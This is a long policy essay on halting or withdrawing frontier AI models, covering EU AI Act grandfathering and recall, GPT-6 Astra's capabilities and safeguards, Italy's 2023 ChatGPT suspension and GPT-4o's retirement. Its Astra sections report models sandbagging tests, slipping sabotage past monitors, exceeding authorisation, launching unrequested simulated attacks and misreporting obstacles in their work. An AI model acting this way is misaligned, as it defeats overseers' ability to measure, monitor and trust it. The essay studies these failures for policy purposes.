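The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, including those behind all the large chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new one on the European market have had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Models that may pose "systemic risk" carry further duties, such as testing for dangers, reducing them and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in the Sanders–Casar bill. A model above that threshold can stay on sale in Europe, subject to these further duties.

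Article 111 temporarily grandfathers older models. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o qualifies, but GPT-5 does not, because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025.

Many of the older models will be gone before the extra time runs out. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027, more than six months before the deadline, so it may never have to bring them into full compliance there. The EU could allow the extra time at little risk because companies replace their models so quickly. Under a ban on new frontier models, they would stop replacing them, and a similar exemption could cover most of the market for years. Drafters who copied Article 111 would therefore need to keep its end date.

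### When an updated model counts as a new one

If old and new models face different rules, a company has a reason to call its latest model an update. The Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission intends to apply it.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the first and usually the longest stage of training. Any later changes the same provider makes to the model, even after release, are part of the same lifecycle. OpenAI could therefore post-train GPT-4o repeatedly without the Commission considering it a new model. On a natural reading, GPT-4o would also keep the 2027 deadline, however much it had improved.

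A different test applies when another company makes the changes. That company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model the size of GPT-4, a third is about 7×10^24 FLOP, roughly seventy times MIRI's limit on post-training. The insurer could fine-tune such a model on every claim it had ever handled and still use far less than this. A company that exceeded the threshold would take on duties only for its own changes.

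These rules are suited to deciding who must supply documentation, since it would make little sense to demand a full set from every firm that adapts a model to its own trade. But the rules would be nearly useless in a freeze, because a provider could make its model much more capable without it ever counting as "new". The amount of computation is also a poor guide to danger. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, while a much longer one may only improve its Portuguese.

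A prohibition needs a stricter test, and the drafts differ on how strict it should be. MIRI's draft would only cap the size of each post-training run. The Sanders–Casar pause would reportedly forbid any change to a covered system, which postpones the question until the pause ends and companies start asking for approval of updates. The best test would probably combine a low limit on computation with a measurement of the model's abilities before and after each change, because the limit alone would miss a small but dangerous update. The United States has already had a long legal dispute over a similar question, that of when repairs to an old power plant make it a new one.

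### The power to recall a model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as keeping it from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from users or disabling it. The distinction makes little difference for a model sold through an API, because the provider can cut off new and existing customers in the same way. It matters more for downloaded weights, because a withdrawal would stop further official downloads, but a recall could not retrieve or disable the copies already made.

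The Commission would normally take several steps before a recall. Its AI Office can demand documents and test the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The office may also open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. A provider can challenge a fine in court. It is less clear whether the Commission could recall a model released before August 2025 while the provider's duties for that model are not yet due.

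The Commission does not appear to have used the recall power by mid-November 2026. This is weak evidence about whether it would, since the power was only three and a half months old and investigations take time. They may take too long for a recall to have much effect. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT less than six months after releasing it, so a careful inquiry could finish after most users had moved to another model. The threat of a recall may work faster than a recall, by persuading a provider to fix its model during the dialogue.

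Even a successful recall would leave a large gap in a law meant to stop superintelligence. It would cover only the European market, so a provider could keep serving the same model from the same computers to customers elsewhere. Article 93 targets supply to the market and doesn't require a provider to delete the weights, so the provider could probably keep using the model for its own research.

### Recall, freeze and withdrawal compared

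Of the three rules, a recall power disrupts the insurer least. The model it uses keeps working and improving, and if the Commission recalls that model, the insurer can switch to another company's. Under a general freeze, it could switch only to another ageing model. Under a general withdrawal, it would have nothing comparable to switch to.

The rules also differ in the proof they require. Before a recall, officials must find evidence against a particular model, while its provider, which knows far more about it, argues against them. This is reasonable for a model that gives out dangerous chemical information, but much less so for superintelligence, because the decisive evidence might not appear until a catastrophe happens. A freeze or a general withdrawal requires no proof that any one model is dangerous, so it also applies to harmless ones.

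Officials will hesitate to recall a model that millions of people and a large part of the economy depend on, and the provider will warn them about the disruption. A legislature ordering a general withdrawal would face even stronger opposition, but it would have to overcome it only once. During a freeze lasting years, customers may come to depend on the surviving models even more than they do now, so an emergency recall would need a fallback arranged in advance, such as a weaker model kept ready to run.

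A freeze and a recall power work better together. A recall power can't replace a ban because it doesn't stop a company from training a stronger model. If a permitted model turns out to be more dangerous than officials thought, a freeze alone, as in MIRI's draft, gives them no clear way to act. The Sanders–Casar bill would provide both, though a recall could be hard to carry out while the department was still hiring. General withdrawal makes the most sense if officials can't tell in time which models are dangerous, or can't stop companies from secretly using models to build better ones.

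## GPT-6 Astra and what a freeze would leave running

A freeze assumes that the models already in service are safe enough to keep, and that a model's abilities stay fixed as long as its weights do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, is a good test of both assumptions because OpenAI has published a long account of what it can do and where its safeguards fall short.

GPT-6 Astra is no longer the newest model of its class. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost.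 A ban that took effect today would freeze GPT-6.2 Astra, but by next summer there would probably be a stronger model to freeze.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the version between GPT-6 Astra and the Astra model it unveiled next. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. A freeze limited to models on sale would keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market but wouldn't stop OpenAI from using it in-house.

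### What Astra can do and what the public gets

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, internal rules that require stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous abilities grow. Astra is the first model to get the highest grade, Critical, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and build working attacks on them in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

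OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the best evidence, which comes from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and watched without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, is weaker evidence, because in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published one from memory.

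Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reported more success against hardened targets, possibly because it gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's result, because the company is withholding the names of the products it attacked to protect people running unpatched versions.

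Ordinary customers get little of this ability. OpenAI reports that the default version completes 2.4 per cent of requests to build a proof-of-concept attack, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved defenders. Anthropic divides its customers in a similar way. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

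The weights that a freeze would preserve contain the dangerous ability, so the public's protection depends on refusals, filters and the choice of approved users. OpenAI plans to broaden access to the more permissive version over time, and a freeze that fixed only the weights would let it do so.

A model can also do harm that no user asked for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model sometimes carried out unrequested attacks in simulation, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's own test was more reassuring, as Astra was given very hard tasks and never went after the tempting targets planted outside them. OpenAI has since added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable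 in other settings, and the British result seems to support this.

MIRI's drafters judged existing AI safe on the evidence available in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a model it was about to release. The drafters' judgement no longer holds for serious harm in general, though it may still hold for superintelligence, since a model that is good at hacking isn't necessarily close to superintelligence.

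### Deployed models as tools for AI research

MIRI's drafters also doubted that existing models could speed up research towards superintelligence by much. Companies now use their models for a good deal of that research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure is rough, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and people supervised the work, but the rise would be steep even if the estimate were far off.

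OpenAI grades its models on "AI self-improvement", their ability to help build better AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 78 per cent on a set of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, below the company's indicative threshold for the High grade. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that grade less than eleven weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that this is the first model graded High for self-improvement that the company has released to the public.

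The evidence suggests that the model speeds up research while people remain in charge, not that it can improve itself unaided. In one of the tests behind the grade, the model gets a single H100 chip and tries to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI cautions that success on this test doesn't show that the model can design and run training at frontier scale.

Faster research is enough to undermine a freeze that covers only sales. The insurer would keep getting the same model, but the developer could use chips kept powered for inference to run thousands of copies that work on its successor. The copies could write training code, prepare data and look for more efficient methods without starting a forbidden training run. The company would then have plans ready to use when the ban ended or if it decided to break the ban.

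AI agents could do a very large amount of labour. Anthropic reported that about 1,000 agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within 30 hours, with limited human help. Formalising a proof means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. The agents worked for up to 30,000 hours in total, and if an hour of their work equalled an hour of a person's, one person would need about 15 years of full-time work to match it. Nobody knows how the two really compare, and a proof is easier to check than a research idea, but a company with a large data centre could repeat the exercise every two days.

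A freeze would therefore have to cover internal use too. The law could require a developer to run in-house only the version it sells and to keep a record of each task for inspectors. Much of that record may already exist, because OpenAI monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools and alerts staff who can stop it. But these monitors check whether the model exceeds its instructions, so they would not flag a researcher who told it to do forbidden work. Inspectors would need their own monitor. They would also have to watch paying customers, since a rival developer could do AI research through the API.

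### How a model with fixed weights gets better

On the day of its release, Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to a model during a long session. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure.

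Nobody retrained Astra between the two tests. A regulator who had measured it with the standard harness on the day a freeze began would have recorded its ability as 62.7 per cent, and a software update could then have raised its score almost to the maximum. The tests used puzzles rather than weapons tasks, and few tasks may respond so strongly to better context management. Still, a test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability.

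Researchers have known about such gains for years. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, surveyed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and choosing the best of several answers. They expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. A few involved fine-tuning, but many did not change the model's weights. One such technique could make a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

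Repeated attempts also help. On Irregular's test of long hacking operations, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, but it solved nine of the ten tasks at least once. An attacker who can try again cares more about the second figure. OpenAI relies on the same effect in one of its machine-learning tests. It runs a harness that uses extra computation to produce strong reference solutions, then ranks the model's ordinary answers against them.

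Companies often improve the model and the harness together, which makes the gains hard to separate. OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside Astra and reported that the pair completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. Under a freeze, the engineers who used to work on new models could work on harnesses instead, so harness improvements might come faster than they do now.

Regulators could respond by retesting frozen models every few months, using the best existing harness and a large inference budget. If a model crossed a danger threshold, its provider would have to restrict it. Retesting would be expensive and would always lag behind the most inventive user, but it would catch much that a check on the weights would miss.

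### The case for keeping tested models

A freeze is defensible even if the models in service are dangerous, because people know more about them than about anything that might replace them. Irregular, the biosecurity group SecureBio and four private red-teaming companies, which attack models to find their weaknesses, tested Astra or its safeguards. Outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR, tested Anthropic's September model before release, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

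Providers can also tighten many safeguards without changing the weights. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer that looks likely to be harmful. A separate system checks the model's reasoning and can stop a task that goes beyond the user's instructions. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. A sensibly drafted freeze would keep all of these measures available.

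Defenders use the same models. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completes every task in OpenAI's set for finding, analysing and patching flaws. A withdrawal would take this help away from hospitals and software makers, while criminals could keep using models whose weights they had downloaded or stolen.

A freeze may make a model less dangerous as a hacking tool over time. If the model's ability stays the same, it can find only so many flaws in a given program, and defenders who run it first can fix them. A stronger model would find new flaws, which defenders would again have to fix before attackers used them. The benefit is limited because programmers keep writing new code, many organisations are slow to install patches, and better harnesses would help the same model find more flaws. It is still an advantage of freezing models over letting them improve, and withdrawing them would give up part of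 it.

The defence is weakest where it depends on past tests. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's own tests of its biological abilities found little progress, while tests by the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. That is a guess, and the firms may have measured different skills, but the possibility that it held back makes it harder to treat a low score as proof of safety.

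OpenAI's monitors have a related weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing and can sometimes get sabotage past them. Astra did this when testers told it to, and it generally broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider could still discover partway through a freeze that the monitor it was relying on no longer worked.

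### Safety fixes that also add ability

At that point the provider would want to retrain the model, but a strict freeze would forbid it. Astra's history suggests that this would be a serious loss. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. New training produced much of that improvement and also made Astra better at staying within limits. Filters can block a bad answer, but they don't make a model less likely to exceed its instructions.

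But this training also makes a better product. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorisation and reported poorly on its work. These were safety problems, but they also gave businesses reason not to trust it with a task. The next version OpenAI released scored higher on professional work and reached the High grade for self-improvement. OpenAI hasn't published how much of that came from fixing these faults. If a freeze had allowed safety fixes, the company could have presented GPT-6.2 Astra as a corrected GPT-6.1, and a regulator who looked only at its conduct might have approved a model that was better at building AI.

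The safety results were also mixed. thezvi reports that OpenAI found the new models easier to trick than before and adjusted their refusals in response. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A regulator would therefore have to check each update for new faults as well as new skills.

A fairly simple law could solve part of the problem by letting providers tighten filters, refusals and access at any time but requiring permission to loosen them. OpenAI has made this easier by training Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, which the company can make stricter without further training. If legislators announced a freeze in advance, they could require every developer to build in such a control before the deadline. The law should also say that training a new filter doesn't count as modifying the model, since the Sanders–Casar pause,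 as reported, forbids changes to a whole "system".

None of this would repair a model that had learned to deceive its monitors. The provider would need to retrain it. If tests then showed that retraining had made it too capable, the regulator would have to either keep the faulty version running or leave users without a model, unless an older one could replace it.

### Going back to an earlier model

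Returning to an earlier model, which looks like a middle course, has a drawback that shows up when Astra is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below come from OpenAI's two accounts of Astra. Irregular produced those in the first row, and SecureBio produced those in the last.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
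| Isolation and file-handling software broken in OpenAI's internal test | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Hacking requests refused despite attempts to trick the model | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model went after a planted forbidden target, without production safeguards | 56% | 0% |
| Harmful biology requests refused, with safeguards on | 66.2% | 82.9% |

Sol can do less damage than Astra but is more likely to do it, so whether going back to Sol would help depends on the threat. A skilled attacker with plenty of time may eventually get round either model's refusals and would gain more from Astra, so Sol is safer against that danger. For accidents in everyday use, Astra is probably safer. The insurer has a further reason to prefer Astra, because its claim files come from strangers, who could hide instructions to the model in them. OpenAI reports that resistance to such instructions rose from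 96.23 per cent before to 99.79 per cent with Astra, which cuts successful attacks from about 38 in a thousand to about 2.

The step back from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6 Astra looks better. It would undo the High grade for self-improvement and restore a model that is harder to trick and, in some tests, easier to monitor. But that model scores about five points lower on Agents' Last Exam and costs users over three times as much for each task on that test. It might also need more chips to do the same work.

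A law requiring every provider to go back one version would have very different effects depending on its date. In October it would have replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in late November it would replace GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The regulator would need to compare the candidate versions' test results before choosing one.

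## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Most of the rules described so far are untried, but one government has already cut its country off from a leading AI service. For four weeks in the spring of 2023, people in Italy could not use ChatGPT unless they hid their location. Users had no warning. Economists later measured the effects on the country's programmers, companies and financial analysts.

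### The order and the way back

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative, and its president issued an urgent order on 30 March. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts the case.

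The order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings: OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about them, and didn't check users' ages although its terms set a minimum of 13. The order therefore banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy until the investigation ended. The ban took effect as soon as the company received the order.

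OpenAI responded by blocking Italian internet addresses from 31 March, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales if it disobeyed. The block withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, but OpenAI kept the model weights and continued to serve the same models elsewhere.

Within days of the ban, the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained that young people, companies and start-ups used ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet Garante Privacy, and they talked by video two days later. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI met the first seven, due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its training data, show it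 to Italian users, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted, and it had to ask users their age.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done all this, and it restored ChatGPT in Italy the same day. It was still researching how to correct false statements, so it offered deletion for the time being. The age check relied on the date of birth that users typed in. None of the seven conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model. In a statement quoted by ANSA (2023), the authority mentioned more information and clearer rights for users.

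OpenAI met those seven conditions in 17 days. The remaining two fell due after the service had returned, and they went less smoothly. The authority had asked for an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI bought newspaper space and gave an interview without agreeing the content first, and the authority objected strongly. The company did not choose a supplier for proper age checks until the end of September. These tasks were harder, but OpenAI had also lost its main reason to hurry. A regulator that wants a problem fixed should probably require the fix before letting the service resume.

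In November 2024 the authority closed its investigation with a decision that included a fine. OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard the case in March 2026. The court annulled the decision solely on jurisdictional grounds and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports. The suspension had taken effect in a day, but three years later the complaints used to justify it were still untested in court.

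In early 2025 the Italian authority used the power again to restrict two Chinese companies' use of Italians' data in DeepSeek, a chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The order could not affect copies of DeepSeek's published weights.

### What programmers did without it

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France through time-stamped public records of work on open projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured the change from Monday and Tuesday of the week before the block to the first Monday and Tuesday of the block, and compared the change in Italy with that in the other two countries. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

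The study's headline finding was that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent for two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are packaged versions of a program ready for others to install, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Italy had roughly 960 such users in the sample, so the fall amounts to about a dozen people a day. Because the numbers are so small, the margin of error runs from a fall of about a tenth to one of about nine-tenths. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did users without an organisation. The study also can't show whether programmers abandoned releases or delayed them by a few days.

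Many Italians looked for ways to get around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and on the first Monday Italian Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, relative to an estimate built from other EU countries. The average rise over the week was 21 points. Tor, a free network that hides a user's location, has concealed entry points called bridges. Their use in Italy rose by about 9 per cent, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost output because they spent time getting around the block, which would explain the quick recovery. The timing is consistent with this, but they couldn't observe whether the people who lost output were the same people who got around the block.

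A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the block. They changed their main measure from releases to whether a user did any productive work on a given day. About 23 per cent did, and the block had no detectable effect on the overall figure.

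The average combined different results for less and more experienced users. Users who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, whom the paper treats as less experienced, became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, the bug reports and small tasks attached to a project, though the evidence for that drop is statistically weak. Account age is a crude measure of skill, because a veteran programmer who joined GitHub in 2018 counts as less experienced.

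One possible reason that beginners worked better without ChatGPT, which they had chosen to use, is that it often gave wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky point to a test by Kabir and colleagues, in which ChatGPT answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions wrongly and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. A beginner could lose hours to one faulty answer. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. Both explanations concern the models of early 2023, and today's models make far fewer mistakes in code. The improvement among beginners is therefore poor evidence of what a withdrawal would do now. So is the 50 per cent fall, which the researchers no longer present as their result.

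### What investors expected

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 companies elsewhere in the EU and in Britain that were similar in industry, size and profitability. They counted a company as exposed to ChatGPT if it worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where the chatbot could help with many tasks. They left out finance, partly because European banks were in turmoil that spring.

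Between 31 March and 28 April, exposed Italian companies did 8.7 per cent worse than the comparison predicted. Other measures of exposure gave figures between 6.8 and 9.2 per cent. Smaller and younger companies were hurt more, perhaps because a cheap chatbot had helped them compete with larger rivals. The Italian market as a whole did not move noticeably.

More than half of the 8.7 per cent is a gain that exposed Italian companies missed. Over those weeks, exposed companies elsewhere in Europe beat other companies by 4.7 percentage points, while those in Italy trailed by about 4. Investors were excited about AI that spring, and the block seems to have kept exposed Italian companies from sharing in the rise.

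The 8.7 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what the block itself cost, because even a 4 per cent loss of value is too large for a month without a chatbot. A company valued at 15 times its annual profit would lose about half of one per cent of its value if the block wiped out all its profit for four weeks. Unless something else depressed these shares, investors must have feared a longer ban or stricter Italian rules. Share prices of exposed companies did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits a fear of future regulation better than a temporary loss of output.

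Expert.AI, a Milan-listed firm, is the company in the study most relevant to a withdrawal. Its shares fell by about 8 per cent on the day of the announcement, six weeks after it had launched a product incorporating GPT. One company's fall on one day is weak evidence, but a general withdrawal would hit this kind of business hardest.

The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. The researchers used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The shared coverage makes the two groups comparable, and the study gives the clearest evidence that the block changed how professionals worked.

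### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. A two-day interruption can easily delay a release, which is a rare event, but it barely changes a broad count of coding activity. A share price reflects what investors expect over many years.

The people studied also differed. Many programmers on GitHub work for themselves or for small firms and can install a VPN in minutes. Bertomeu and colleagues note that employees of listed companies are often not allowed to use one on the office network. Programmers also had a good substitute in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that GitHub built with OpenAI, which kept working in Italy throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Google didn't offer it in Europe until July. Analysts who wanted help with writing and summarising had fewer substitutes.

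Italy's suspension is a weak guide to the effects of a general withdrawal. VPNs worked because OpenAI was still serving France and Austria, whereas a worldwide order would leave no foreign service to connect to. People also expected ChatGPT to come back soon, so few had reason to rebuild anything. GPT-4 was two weeks old when the block began, and most companies had not yet built a model into their own software through an API. On the other hand, four weeks gave people little time to adapt, and a longer suspension might have caused less disruption per week once they had found other ways to work.

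The case shows that a state can make a chatbot unavailable to most of its people overnight. It also shows that in 2023 an advanced economy could lose one for a month without visible harm to its stock market or total output of open-source code.

### Use and dependence

Far more people use ChatGPT now. It had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number at 800 million in October 2025. But the harm from a withdrawal depends on how much users would lose after switching to their best alternative. User counts don't measure this dependence, since they include both someone who asks for a recipe and a hospital that drafts its discharge letters with the model.

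A firm can gauge its dependence on a model by asking how quickly it could switch to another, whether older software could do the job, and whether its staff could manage without either. A general withdrawal would rule out switching to another model. An insurer that uses a model to draft claims assessments has fairly low dependence as long as it keeps clerks who can assess claims. If it dismisses them, its dependence rises sharply, even though it may send the model the same number of requests each day. Surveying firms only on whether they use AI would miss this change.

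Productivity studies have a similar gap. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite experiments in which AI helped people with customer support and routine writing, and the least experienced gained most. Studies of Copilot found that programmers benefited too. These experiments measure what people gain when they first receive a tool. The loss when the tool is withdrawn could be smaller than that gain if people learned something from using it, or much larger if they have forgotten the old method or their employer no longer pays for that method.

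Outages are a limited test of what happens when a model is withdrawn. They stop a service without notice, but most last hours, and customers who know the service will return usually just wait. An outage can show which software fails when a model stops responding, but not much about how well a firm would cope after three months. Outages also tend to affect every country at once, so researchers lack the unaffected neighbouring countries that made the Italian studies possible.

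### What notice is worth

A hypothetical company with 30 employees sells a product that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the figures into customers' accounts. It sends every invoice to a single model. Its 500 customers each pay €1,000 a month, for a total of €500,000. Each month, wages and rent cost €400,000 and the model costs €50,000, leaving a profit of €50,000. The company has €1 million in the bank.

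If one provider withdraws its model without notice and others stay on sale, the company's programmers might need two weeks to connect and test a replacement. The company would spend about €200,000 on wages and rent during that time while earning nothing, but most customers would probably stay.

If every provider has to withdraw on the same day, the company must go back to older software that recognises text on standard forms. Assuming the rebuild takes four months and customers stop paying immediately, the company runs out of money halfway through the third month. If a lender keeps it in business, it will have spent €1.6 million by the time the new product is ready. That product makes more mistakes, so it sells for 30 per cent less, and perhaps 60 per cent of the customers remain.

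With twelve months' notice, the company can do the same rebuild while the old product still earns money. If the work costs an extra €300,000, a year's profit of €600,000 covers it. The company can also test both versions on the same invoices before it switches. More customers might stay, perhaps 80 per cent.

| Case | Time without a product | One-off cost | Monthly income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
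| One model withdrawn, no notice | 2 weeks | €200,000 | about €500,000 |
| All models withdrawn, no notice | 4 months | €1.6 million | €210,000 |
| All models withdrawn, 12 months' notice | none | €300,000 | €280,000 |

A year's notice saves this company €1.3 million and probably keeps it in business. Its income still falls by more than two-fifths because the older software is worse, and it must cut its costs by about a third to survive. A year gives it time to make much of that cut by not replacing people who leave. However long the notice, its customers will spend more time correcting invoices.

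Most of the saving comes from the first few months of notice. Once the company has rebuilt its product, further notice mainly adds months of income from the old one. Six months would probably be enough for this company. A hospital that must test new software on patients' records and retrain its staff could need much longer.

Notice also helps only those who believe the deadline will hold. The invoice company has to spend €300,000 on a worse product that it will never need if the legislature changes its mind. If its managers expect a reversal, they will put off the work and be no better prepared at the deadline than the Italians were in 2023.

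## Three withdrawals of single models

Italy lost access to a whole service in 2023, but more often a single model becomes unavailable while others stay on sale. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT even though a devoted minority of users wanted to keep it. The US government told its own agencies to stop using Claude, and a few months later it forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's launch.

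### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that no other model had been the default for so long, excluding the original ChatGPT model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People who relied on the older model complained that they had received no warning, and gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o.

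OpenAI backed down within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers only, and Sam Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement, Nairametrics (2026) reports. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The reversal probably also took few extra resources, because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for API customers.

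For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that used the protest's hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13 per cent of the posts described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and one creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business. About 27 per cent described a personal attachment, often to a named companion, and about 6 per cent described both.

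Lai also found demands about rights in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9 per cent of posts that didn't. Among posts with words such as "forced" the share was 52 per cent, but there were only 31 of these. Grief was about equally common whether or not a post mentioned choice. Complaints about choice and claims about rights are close in meaning, so some of the link may come from how Lai defined them. Still, the link suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. OpenAI might have avoided some of it by leaving the old model on the menu for a few months.

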